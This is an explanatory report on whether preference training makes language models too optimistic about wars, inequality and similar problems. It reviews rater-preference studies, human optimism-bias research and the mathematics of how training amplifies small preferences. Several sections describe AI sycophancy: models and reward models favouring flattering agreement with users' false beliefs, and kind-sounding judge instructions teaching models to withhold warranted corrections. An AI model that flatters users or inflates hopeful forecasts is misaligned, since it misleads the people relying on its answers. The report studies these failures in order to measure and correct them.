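# Does preference training make language models too optimistic about hard problems?

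## Preference training, and what makes optimism unwarranted

Companies that build AI assistants start with a language model that predicts text, then tune it. Part of this tuning, called preference training, uses judgments from people or other models about which of two answers to the same request is better. Preference training helped make chatbots pleasant to use, but it is also known to make them drift towards whatever the judges like, including things they like for bad reasons. Optimism may be one of those things. If people rate a hopeful answer about war, inequality or climate change above an accurate one, a model tuned on their ratings may come to give answers in which hard problems turn out better than the evidence suggests.

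Testing that suspicion is awkward, mostly because the word "optimistic" covers several different things.

### One question, two answers

In an invented example, a civil war has gone on for eleven years, and a user asks whether it will end within the next twelve months. One assistant replies that there are real grounds for hope because both sides have sent delegates to talks, a neighbouring state has offered to guarantee a ceasefire, and local groups have reopened two roads for aid. Near the end of its reply, it puts the chance of peace by then at about 10%. A second assistant also puts the chance at about 10%, but says the war will probably go on, since four earlier ceasefires collapsed and both armies still have foreign money.

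The two answers differ in tone, meaning how cheerful or gloomy the wording is. They also differ in framing, because the first presents the war through its possible solutions and signs of progress. "Hopeful framing" will mean that kind of presentation, whatever probability comes with it. Both answers give the same chance of peace. If the gloomy answer gave 30% instead, it would be the more optimistic forecast, even though it would still read as the gloomier of the two.

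A blunt reply can even be more optimistic than a warm one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these training methods, illustrates style with two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation. The blunt, low-empathy reply opens with "You'll be fine". The warm one sympathises and suggests a practice run, but doesn't predict how the talk will go.

Many real answers contain no number. A phrase such as "peace is within reach" still implies a probability, though readers may infer different ones.

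### How developers make an assistant

The standard recipe dates from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022, and Lambert sets it out in three steps. Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given a question about the capital of France, a base model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers therefore begin by training it to imitate example answers, which teaches it to answer questions as an assistant would. Early recipes used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people.

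Next, the developer collects several answers to the same prompt, and a rater, either a person or a model, judges which are better. The developer uses many of these judgments to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. In the last step, the assistant writes answers to more prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the assistant moves from its behavior at the start of this step. InstructGPT's training used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step. The formulas are given with the account of how training amplifies a preference.

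A comparison between answers gives a model less information than an example answer to imitate. A rater who picks the hopeful answer about the civil war usually doesn't record why. The reason may have been its warmth, the detail about the ceasefire guarantee, or just its length, and the reward model can distinguish these only by using patterns across thousands of other choices.

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant directly on the pairs of answers. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. With either method, the assistant can pick up a bias in the raters' choices.

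Preference-training recipes have changed since 2022, and models now do much of the rating. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a model's judgement costs under a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that model-made data is less noisy than human data but more biased, so a model that slightly favours hopeful prose will favour it nearly every time. In some open recipes, nobody judges the individual answers. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the "chosen" answers came from a large Qwen model and the "rejected" ones from a tiny Qwen model, so any lean towards hope would have to come from differences between the two models' prose.

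Developers also use a growing share of their computing to train models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Nobody can immediately check a prediction about whether a war will end within a year. Raters still judge the answers to such questions, unless a developer trains on past forecasting questions with known outcomes.

### When optimism is unwarranted

Let *p* be the probability of a good outcome that an answer states or implies, and *q* the probability supported by the evidence available at the time. The optimism is unwarranted when *p* − *q* is greater than zero. For a bad outcome the sign reverses, so a probability that is too low is optimistic. If the evidence supports a 10% chance of a good outcome in the civil war, a grim answer that gives 30% is 20 points too optimistic, while the 10% forecast in a cheerful answer matches the evidence. A high probability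 can also be warranted, because some problems are on their way to being solved.

The difficulty is that nobody observes *q*. Researchers have to use a stand-in.

The most direct way to tell whether a model's optimism is unwarranted is to compare its forecasts with outcomes over a large set of events that have since resolved. A single event is almost no evidence. If a model gives a war a 30% chance of ending and the war does end, that hardly vindicates the forecast. But suppose a model averages 30% over 200 such questions and 20 of the wars end. The signed error, which is the average of forecast minus outcome, is then +20 points. It shows the direction of the mistake, which the usual calibration scores don't. Cho and Koshiyama (2026) point out in *OptimismBench*, a test of directional bias in the probabilities that language models give, that a model with a calibration error of 5 could lean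 towards optimism, towards pessimism, or neither way. The events also have to resolve after the model's training text ends, because otherwise the test measures memory.

Base rates are available sooner. We can count how often comparable wars ended within a year, but the result depends on whether we compare with all civil wars, those older than ten years, or only those with talks under way. A good forecaster may also have reasons to depart from the base rate. A test that uses base rates has to avoid stating them in the question. When Cho and Koshiyama included the base rate in the scenario, every model's answers matched it on average, and the lean appeared only when the models had to estimate a probability themselves.

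For questions that will not be settled for decades, such as how much the planet will warm by 2100, expert assessments may be the only available check on whether a model's answer is too optimistic. Experts disagree and have leanings of their own, so the range of their estimates is a better standard than any single figure. An answer more optimistic than the whole range is suspect, but it is hard to call an answer within the range too optimistic.

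### The human optimism bias and its critics

If raters are optimists themselves, it would be less surprising if they rewarded optimism. Psychologists have argued for more than four decades about whether people are generally too optimistic. Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, asked 258 college students how their own chances of 42 events compared with their classmates'. On average, the students rated their chances as above average for good events and below average for bad ones, which cannot be true of the whole group. Sharot (2011), in *The optimism bias*, makes the broader claim that people overestimate the likelihood of good events and underestimate that of bad ones, such as divorce and cancer, and calls this one of the most robust biases in psychology.

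Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: a cautionary note*, objected that unbiased people can produce the same data. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) work through an example in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*. About 6% of people in the UK get lung cancer. Suppose everyone knows their own future and compares their risk with the average person's on a scale from −3 to +3. The 6% who will fall ill circle +3, and the other 94% circle a cautious −1. The group average is 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76, which a researcher would read as optimism, although every respondent knew the truth and answered sensibly. The average is negative because the scale stops at +3, which is too low for the 6% to balance the rest.

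Small samples make this worse because they tend to contain too few unlucky people. A third artefact is that noisy estimates of rare events drift towards the middle of the scale, which distorts the comparison between oneself and the average person. If artefacts explain the findings, people should look pessimistic about rare good events, as some earlier studies had found. Harris and colleagues ran five studies that controlled for the artefacts and found no remaining optimism.

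The defenders have two replies. *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism*, a review of three decades of research, separates four kinds of optimism and argues that the criticisms apply mainly to one, the group comparison with an average person. The definition above uses a different method, comparing an estimate with an outside standard. For the second reply, Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, cite a series of experiments in which people revised their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Critics, including Harris and Hahn, had reported the same asymmetry for neutral events, which would make it another artefact. Garrett and Sharot tested 100 new participants and did not find the asymmetry for neutral events. Much of this dispute is between the same two camps, and it does not look settled.

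The dispute may matter less here than it seems to, because the optimism that Weinstein and Sharot describe concerns people's own lives. In a talk for Big Think, Sharot reported that 75% of people were optimistic about the future of their own families, while only 30% thought the next generation would do better than the current one. Raters who read answers about war and inequality may therefore start out pessimistic. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change longitudinally predicts low pro-environmental behaviour* (2025) offers some evidence to the contrary. It reports that 47.2% of participants gave more weight to good news and 32.7% to bad, though the effect was small. In any case, a rater can prefer a hopeful answer without believing it, because it seems kinder or gives the user something to do.

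### A lean in the language itself

Optimism could also come from the text the base model learned from, before any rater sees an answer. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2014), Dodds, Clark and colleagues took the most common words from 24 collections of text in ten languages, including books, news, tweets, film subtitles and song lyrics. They paid native speakers for about five million ratings of how the words made them feel, from 1 (saddest) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (happiest). The median word scored above 5 in all 24 collections.

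Other researchers objected that the survey, which marked its scale with cartoon faces, had nudged the ratings upwards. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2015), in *Reply to Garcia et al*, answered that plain words were rated neutral, with "the" at 4.98 and "of" at 4.94, and that the median for words shared with a rival survey differed by only 0.07. That seems a fair defence of the word scores, but it does not show that a positive vocabulary leads to optimistic forecasts. Dodds and colleagues warn that the bias belongs to the vocabulary as a whole and that particular texts can be dark. A model trained on decades of war reporting has also learned how often ceasefires fail.

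The limited evidence on this rival cause is mixed. If cheerful vocabulary drove the probabilities, models should be more optimistic in Spanish, the most positive language in the word study, than in Chinese, the least positive. Cho and Koshiyama ran 17 models in six languages and found average scores of +8.0 in Spanish and +7.4 in Chinese, a gap much smaller than the differences between models. This is a weak test, because each model learns from all the languages at once. On the other hand, *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from weak ones, found that the base and tuned versions of one Qwen model were about equally lenient, recognising 19.0% and 19.2% of the weak proposals. Because the base model was already lenient, preference training probably didn't cause the leniency, unless the model picked it up from other assistants' writing in its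 training text.

### Biases that resemble optimism

Several other faults can make a forecast too hopeful, and each would need a different remedy. The civil war figures below are also invented.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users when the facts warrant correcting them. For example, a sycophantic model might put the chance of peace at 35% for a user who writes that peace is near and at 3% for one who writes that the war is hopeless. An optimistic model would overestimate the chance by about the same amount for both users.

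An overconfident model gives probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. If it gives the war a 1% chance of ending when the evidence supports 10%, it is both overconfident and too pessimistic.

Yes-bias is a tendency to overrate whichever outcome the question names. The model gives 30% when asked whether the war will end, where the evidence supports 10%, and 97% when asked whether it will continue, where the evidence supports 90%. It looks optimistic only on the first question. This is a problem for *OptimismBench*, where Cho and Koshiyama add the probability a model gives a good outcome to the probability it gives the opposite outcome, subtract 100, and call the result Skew. They read a positive Skew as optimism. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored +13.1, but its average probabilities for good and for bad outcomes were both about six or seven points above 50, which Cho and Koshiyama describe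 as joint inflation. Skew can also miss optimism. A model that gives success 80% and failure 20%, where the evidence supports an even chance, is badly optimistic but has a Skew of zero.

Status quo bias is a tendency to underestimate the chance of any kind of change. A model with this bias looks pessimistic when it gives a war only a 4% chance of ending. It looks optimistic when it gives a shaky democracy a 1% chance of a coup this year, though the evidence supports 5%. A test needs to include both good and bad changes to distinguish this bias from optimism.

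Preference training may also make models nicer without making them more optimistic. In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models answer social surveys in the role of ordinary people. The models' answers were slightly kinder and more socially approved than those of real respondents. A kinder survey answer isn't a forecast, so this finding doesn't show that the models are too optimistic about hard problems.

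### What the hypothesis requires

For preference training to be what makes models too optimistic about hard problems, all of the following have to be true:

1. Raters prefer hopeful answers on these questions even when a sober answer is at least as accurate, and it is the hope they prefer, rather than the length or practical detail that often comes with it.
2. Training picks up that preference and strengthens it, in spite of the penalty for straying from the starting model and whatever else the developer trains for.
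3. The change reaches the stated or implied probabilities. If it stops at tone and framing, the forecasts are untouched, though readers may still come away with the wrong idea.
4. The probabilities end up above what the evidence supports. A model that moves from 5% to 10% on a war with a 10% chance of ending has improved.
5. The excess is missing, or clearly smaller, in the same model before preference training, so that neither the base model's text nor the imitation of example answers accounts for it.

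## What human and automated raters reward

Preference training can make models too hopeful only if raters prefer hopeful answers. Companies mostly keep their ratings private, so the evidence comes from a few public collections of choices between answers. The best known comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Researchers use language models to mark which reply in each pair is friendlier, longer or more confident, then check which of these qualities are more common in the winning replies.

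### A cheerful tone wins votes

In 2025, newer models on Chatbot Arena seemed more emotional than older ones, and Arena, the organisation behind the site, wanted to know whether this was winning them votes. It used a Gemini model to classify the chatbot's side of each conversation as one of five tones. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic, encouraging and cheerful, "neutral" meant calm and factual with little emotion, and "very negative" meant angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive. Arena told the Gemini model to ignore the user's messages and how positive or negative the subject matter was.

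Because of that last instruction, the label doesn't depend on what the reply predicts. A cheerful explanation of why a civil war will probably drag on is labeled positive, while a flat prediction of peace by spring is labeled neutral.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also did well, beating neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65%. Arena attributes this to people who ask a chatbot to "roast" them and get what they asked for. Neutral answers lost to every tone except the mildly negative one. This could put careful forecasts at a disadvantage, since a sober answer about a war normally has the calm, factual tone that is labeled neutral here. But it is unclear how far the penalty applies to such questions, because Arena suspects that neutral answers do worst in creative and open-ended tasks.

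The win rates are raw comparisons, and cheerful answers may win for other reasons, such as being longer or coming from better models. Arena's main analysis partly corrects for this with a logistic regression that estimates both each model's strength and how much each feature of an answer changes its chance of winning. The features included length, formatting, the number of emojis and tone. After this adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

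Arena also ran the regression with only emojis and tone, and positive tone kept a strong effect. But because this run left out length and formatting, the estimate for tone can include their effects. Nobody assigned the tones at random either, and Arena warns that a positive tone may go along with better answers.

An economist's analysis of votes from the same site, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), reached a similar result. It treats each vote as a consumer's choice between two products and lets tastes vary with the request. On average, voters preferred positive answers to neutral ones and strongly disliked negative or tentative ones. Caoui's statistical model also includes benchmark scores, so it is less likely that positive answers won just because more capable language models wrote them. The paper is a preliminary draft, and because it uses votes from the same site,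 it doesn't show whether other raters have the same preferences.

Style also seems to matter most where answers are hard to check. Caoui estimates that users got more value from chatbots in July 2025 than a year earlier, and that better tone, readability and formatting accounted for at least 44% of the gain for practical guidance requests. For coding, the estimate was about 29%, and more capable models accounted for the rest.

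### Answers that read as more optimistic

Tone labels leave out what an answer claims. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, come closer to the question, because one of the 40 traits they track is whether an answer "is more optimistic" than its rival. Their software starts from pairs of answers on which people have already voted. A Gemini model marks which answer in each pair shows a trait more, or marks the trait as not applicable. The software then compares these marks with the votes and combines two measures into a score called strength:

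strength = kappa × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the two answers differ in the trait. Kappa measures how well the trait matches the votes, beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 if voters choose the answer with more of the trait half the time, 1 if they always do, and −1 if they never do. The product of relevance and kappa is roughly the share of all pairs in which the answer with more of the trait won, minus the share in which it lost.

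In PRISM, a collection of about 8,000 rated conversations on controversial and value-laden subjects, optimism has a relevance of 0.22 and a kappa of 0.27. This means that about 22 of every 100 pairs differ in optimism. Raters chose the more optimistic answer in about 14 of those and the less optimistic one in about eight, which gives a strength of 0.06.

Findeis and colleagues also analysed 10,000 Arena conversations from the summer of 2024 and the 10,000 pairs of MultiPref, which has ratings from experts, non-experts and a language model. The table shows the strength of optimism and some other traits in all three datasets, using only the human ratings for MultiPref.

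| The answer that... | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| is more factually correct | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| uses a more enthusiastic tone | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| is more optimistic | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| acknowledges limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

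Raters in all three collections preferred more optimistic answers, but this preference was much weaker than their preference for longer ones. Its strength score is low partly because the two answers seldom differ in optimism. They did so in only 12% of Arena pairs and 13% of MultiPref pairs, probably because many people were asking for help with code. When the answers did differ, raters chose the more optimistic one about 58% of the time in Arena, 70% in MultiPref and 64% in PRISM. These percentages matter more than the strength scores for a model answering questions about war or inequality, because answers to such questions are much more likely to differ in optimism.

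It is less clear how the Gemini model interpreted "more optimistic", since the phrase came with no definition. Findeis and colleagues list it under tone, beside friendliness and politeness, and cite Arena's tone study for it. Two of the researchers checked the software's marks by hand for ten traits, but not for optimism. The marks also depend on which model makes them. In a separate comparison of chatbots, GPT-5.1-Chat scored −0.04 on optimism relative to GPT-4o when Gemini did the marking, and −0.24 when Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

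Other qualities could also explain the votes. A reply that describes six peace initiatives is longer than one that describes two, and it probably reads as more hopeful. Voters like long answers, so they might choose it without caring whether it is hopeful. The strength score treats each trait separately, so it can't rule this out.

Raters seem to care about accuracy. When the Gemini model rated one answer as more factually correct, raters chose that answer about 68% of the time in Arena and 76% in the other two collections. In each collection, they favored accuracy more strongly than optimism. But accuracy is also one of the traits the model judges worst. When the model and the human checkers both marked the trait as applicable, they picked the same answer only 64% of the time.

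### Confidence and doubt

In the Arena data, making confident statements has a strength of +0.10, and acknowledging limitations or uncertainty has a strength of −0.05. When two answers differed in how much uncertainty they admitted, voters chose the one that admitted more only about 41% of the time. This fits Caoui's finding that voters dislike tentative answers.

Overconfidence can make a forecast too gloomy as well as too hopeful; a model might, for example, all but rule out peace. A preference for confidence would make forecasts too hopeful only if raters, or the model, already leaned towards the hopeful side. In that case, it could turn "there is some chance of peace" into "peace is coming".

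Arena's voters may also be unusual in penalizing doubt. Admitting uncertainty had a strength of +0.01 in MultiPref and −0.01 in PRISM, where the margin of error reached zero. On the value-laden subjects that most resemble war and inequality, raters showed little sign of penalizing an answer for admitting that nobody knows. They still rewarded confident statements as strongly as Arena's voters did, so an honest answer may do best if it is firm about what the evidence does support.

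### Agreement with the user

Raters might also reward hopeful answers indirectly, by rewarding agreement. If a user writes that peace is surely near, an assistant that agrees will sound hopeful regardless of what it would have said unprompted. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much raters favour agreement and whether the agreement was deserved.

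Only undeserved agreement counts as sycophancy. A language model grades each reply by first labelling the user's claims, for example as valid, invalid, contested or unsupported, and then rating the reply's agreeability on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test items, the grader matched the majority view of three human labellers 92% of the time on whether a reply agreed inappropriately. In all 24 mismatches, the grader marked the agreement as inappropriate and the human majority did not.

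Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied this grader to conversations from Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Community Alignment in which the user had made a claim. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. For Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four replies, which the researchers split into pairs. The gap in the last column is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

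| Collection | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Two other language models graded part of the data, and their grades also showed positive gaps in every collection. However, any two graders gave the same grade for which reply in a pair was more validating, or whether the two were tied, in only 54% to 61% of cases.

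Much of this preference is for agreement with users who were right. On valid factual claims, the gap was +14.5 points in HH-RLHF, +14.2 in Arena and +4.1 in Community Alignment. When the grader looked only for inappropriate agreement, the gaps shrank to +2.3, +2.0 and +0.1. Preferred replies were also 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points less likely to push back against sound claims. So some of the apparent preference for flattery is a reasonable dislike of needless correction.

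The exceptions differ between collections. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Arena voters favoured the more validating reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters leaned against it by 2.3. Higher stakes raised the overall gap from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Arena but cut it from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. The gap was generally larger for users who seemed closed to disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the raters' role matters, because an Arena visitor picks a favourite, whereas someone in a project about diverse values may weigh the reply more carefully. A developer could therefore reduce the pressure to agree by changing who rates replies and what they are asked to judge.

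A claim about whether a war will end would probably count as contested and factual. For such claims, the gaps were +9.8 in HH-RLHF, +7.8 in Arena and +1.1 in Community Alignment, so there is some pressure to agree with users on the kind of question this report covers. But the study didn't record whether users were hopeful or gloomy, and agreeing with a gloomy user produces a gloomy answer. Sharot reported survey figures in which people were much less hopeful about the next generation than about their own families. If users express similar views to chatbots, a preference for agreement could make answers about society too pessimistic.

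### When the rater is a model

Developers now use models for much of the rating, so human preferences only partly determine what gets rewarded. In MultiPref, GPT-4 Turbo rated the same pairs as people did, and it generally favoured the same traits, but more strongly. The strength of the preference for longer answers was 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the model may follow simpler rules than people do.

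Optimism is not among the five traits on which MultiPref's raters differed most, so any two groups of raters differ in their scores for optimism by at most about 0.06. But the human score is only 0.05, so GPT-4 Turbo could still favour optimistic answers about twice as strongly as people do.

Reward models are automated raters too, though they learn from human choices. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied what small reward models learn from PRISM and Community Alignment. They trained the same model on 25 random subsets of each collection. To separate general rules from memorised exceptions, they compared how well the model ranked each pair of answers when the pair was in its training data and when it was new. The general rules were crude. On new pairs, the reward models tended to favour longer and more complex answers, and answers that complied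 with the request. They had to memorise cases in which people had preferred a short answer or a refusal. Features that measured sycophancy added little.

In PRISM, where the answers came from 21 different chatbots, the strongest influence was which chatbot had written the answer. The reward models had learned to recognise and favour the style of popular chatbots. If those chatbots happened to write hopefully, a reward model could come to favour hopeful prose along with the rest of their style, even if nobody preferred it.

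A study of HH-RLHF offers weak evidence that people prefer supportive replies. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models to predict which reply people had chosen. They report that the models' decisions depended more on safety and "supportive framing" in context than on single keywords. But "supportive framing" is a loose description, and none of the four features they measured separately (length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the request) measures how hopeful a reply is.

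Developers can also tell an automated judge what to value. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant instructions of this kind can produce sycophancy. They started with about 3,600 values that other researchers had found in real conversations with an AI assistant. They chose 20 because they seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, including empathy, courtesy, mentorship and supportiveness. Claude Opus then wrote two sets of marking instructions for each value, one emphasising the value and the other emphasising its opposite. Its prompt did not mention sycophancy.

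Under the instructions for supportiveness, the best answers encourage the user, validate the user's views and "avoid expressing doubt or uncertainty that might undermine their confidence", and the judge must penalise answers that highlight limitations. Suppose a user writes that a civil war is nearly over. A judge following these instructions would mark down a reply that mentioned the four ceasefires that had already failed, even though those failures are the best evidence about whether a fifth will hold.

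The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, under each set of instructions, then tested it on 3,328 messages written to elicit agreement with dubious claims. Models whose judges emphasised the value agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% under the opposite instructions and 37.89% under neutral ones. The 2.95-point gap between emphasising the value and the opposite had grown during training. Emphasising the value produced the higher rate for all 20 values, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

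The effects are modest, and the researchers picked these values because they expected trouble. Among 20 values drawn at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows that a kind-sounding instruction can teach a model to withhold a warranted correction, but not how often this happens in commercial training. It also measured agreement rather than forecasts, so the link between supportiveness and optimism is inferred from the wording of the instructions.

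The last part of the Meta study found a larger effect that involved no rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 finished models with a paragraph describing the user placed directly before the user's message. This raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of some other person made little difference, and a long stretch of unrelated science and coding questions slightly reduced agreement. The users were synthetic and the messages were designed to elicit inappropriate agreement, so the size of the effect in ordinary use may be quite different. Still, a stored profile describing the user as a hopeful peace activist might be enough to make a chatbot's answers about a war rosier. Tests for optimism should therefore leave out the stored profile or vary it on purpose.

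### Hope with accuracy held fixed

None of these analyses compares a hopeful answer with a sober one of equal accuracy. They use existing answers without matching them, and hopeful answers differ from sober ones in many ways at once.

A fairly simple experiment could separate the possible preferences. Raters would read two replies about the civil war with the same length and facts, both putting the chance of peace within a year at 10%. One reply would open with the talks and the reopened roads, and the other with the failed ceasefires. If raters chose the first more often, that would show a preference for hopeful framing. Other raters would read two replies that were identical except that one gave the chance as 10% and the other as 30%. If the evidence supported 10%, a preference for the 30% reply would be a preference for unwarranted optimism.

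The two results could easily differ. Most raters can't tell whether 10% or 30% is the better estimate, so they might like the more hopeful wording but be indifferent to the number. The experiment should also give some raters the evidence on earlier ceasefires, to see whether any preference for the higher number remains once they can judge it.

So far, the evidence that raters like a positive tone is fairly strong, at least for Arena's voters. The preference appears in the raw win rates and in analyses that partly account for formatting and model quality. The evidence that raters like optimistic claims rests mainly on a three-word label that a language model applied without a definition, and that label may mostly reflect tone. A preference for tone alone could still distort forecasts, but only if training a model to sound cheerful also leads it to assign higher probabilities to good outcomes.

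## How training turns a small rater preference into a habit

A slight preference among raters can become a strong one in a model trained on their choices. Suppose raters choose the hopeful answer about the civil war over the sober one 55% of the time. A model that matched their split would give the sober answer 45% of the time. Preference training can reduce that to 12%, or even 2%, and two formulas explain why.

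### From choices to scores

A reward model has to turn choices between pairs of answers into a score for each answer. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score, written r, and that only the difference between two scores affects how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

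P is a probability, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. If the gap between their scores is 1.10, the higher-scoring answer wins 75% of the time. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds, so a 55% preference corresponds to a gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

Nobody observes these scores directly. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible.

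### From scores to answers

In the last step, the developer adjusts the assistant to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(new ‖ old)

"Old" is the model at the start of this step and "new" is the model in training. The KL divergence measures how far apart they are. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. It is zero when the models are identical. The developer chooses β (beta), which sets how heavily this distance counts against the reward.

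The best solution has a simple form:

new(y) = old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here old(y) and new(y) are the probabilities of answer y to a given prompt before and after training, r(y) is its reward, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. So an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) explains that direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, aims at the same solution if raters' choices fit the method's assumptions.

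With only two answers, training multiplies the odds of the hopeful one by exp(gap/β). The table applies this formula to the gap of 0.20. In the last column, the sober answer gets an extra 0.30 for accuracy.

| β | Hopeful share, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50%, with the accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 45% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 86% | 12% |

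At β = 1, a model that starts with an even split ends up matching the raters. Weaker penalties magnify the majority's preference. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes the same effect as raising each answer's share of the raters' support to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, that power is ten, so if raters split 55 to 45, the same model would give the majority's answer more than seven times as often as the other. With no penalty, it would always give the higher-scoring answer. Values of β this low are not unusual. For example, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues trained models with reward-model scores and a β between 0.05 and 0.2 in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026).

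The example assumes there are only two answers, the reward model has learned the 55% preference exactly, and training reaches the best solution for this prompt. Real training only approximates that solution, and one network answers every prompt, so habits learned on other prompts can affect its answers about wars. β also means little without the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Taken literally, the formula would turn the 64% preference for more optimistic answers in PRISM into a hopeful share of 99.7% at β = 0.1, which is hard to believe of a real chatbot.

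A reward for accuracy changes the gap between the two answers' rewards. In the last column of the table, the sober answer's extra 0.30 outweighs the raters' preference for hope, so weaker penalties now make the sober answer more common. With an extra 0.10 instead, the hopeful share would still reach 73% at β = 0.1. If both answers put the chance of peace at 10%, they are equally accurate, so the accuracy reward cancels out and only the preference for hope affects the result. The accuracy reward can therefore keep the forecast accurate without stopping the framing from becoming more hopeful.

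### Which traits grow

A real model can give countless answers to a prompt, each with its own score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what training does to a trait that some of those answers share. They were interested in agreement with a user's false belief, but their first theorem holds for any trait with a bounded measure g. (They write β for the inverse of the β used here, so the formulas below are converted.)

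average g after − average g before = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the old model's answers. It is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to have larger exp(r/β). So a trait spreads if the old model's high-reward answers already have more of it than its other answers.

For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the right-hand side becomes p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where p is the share of answers with the trait before training, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(r/β) with and without it. In the two-answer example at β = 0.1, setting the sober answer's reward to zero gives m₁ = 7.4, m₀ = 1 and Z = 4.2. The hopeful share therefore rises 38 points, from 50% to 88%.

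If a model's longer answers are also more optimistic, raters' preference for length alone could make the model more optimistic. The developer would then need to change how training rewards length.

With a strong penalty, training makes a trait more common when answers that have it earn a higher average reward than answers that don't. With a weak penalty, a few very high-scoring answers can make a trait more common even if its average reward is lower. Suppose all sober answers score 0, while 95% of hopeful answers score −0.1 and the other 5% score 0.5. Hopeful answers score worse on average, and at β = 1 their share falls from 50% to 49%. At β = 0.1, training makes the few high-scoring answers so much more common that the hopeful share rises to 89%, an increase that a developer comparing only average rewards would miss.

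Shapira and colleagues then asked what kind of rater bias creates the gap in average reward. Only comparisons between an answer with the trait and an answer without it matter. The bias is the log-odds that raters prefer the answer with the trait, averaged over all such pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, this average equals the reward gap. Otherwise, the bias creates the gap only if it is large enough to outweigh the model's errors.

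Strong rejection of a few hopeful answers with obvious mistakes can outweigh a mild preference for hopeful answers in most comparisons. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the hopeful answer in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth it contains an obvious mistake and 95% reject it. The average log-odds of preferring the hopeful answer are 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94, or about −0.11, so the reward leans towards sober answers.

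Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models give higher scores to answers that endorse a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong belief or a challenge to a correct answer. They generated 128 answers to each prompt, half endorsing the mistake and half correcting it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers produced more agreement with the user on the prompts where endorsements scored higher, and less on the others.

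Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

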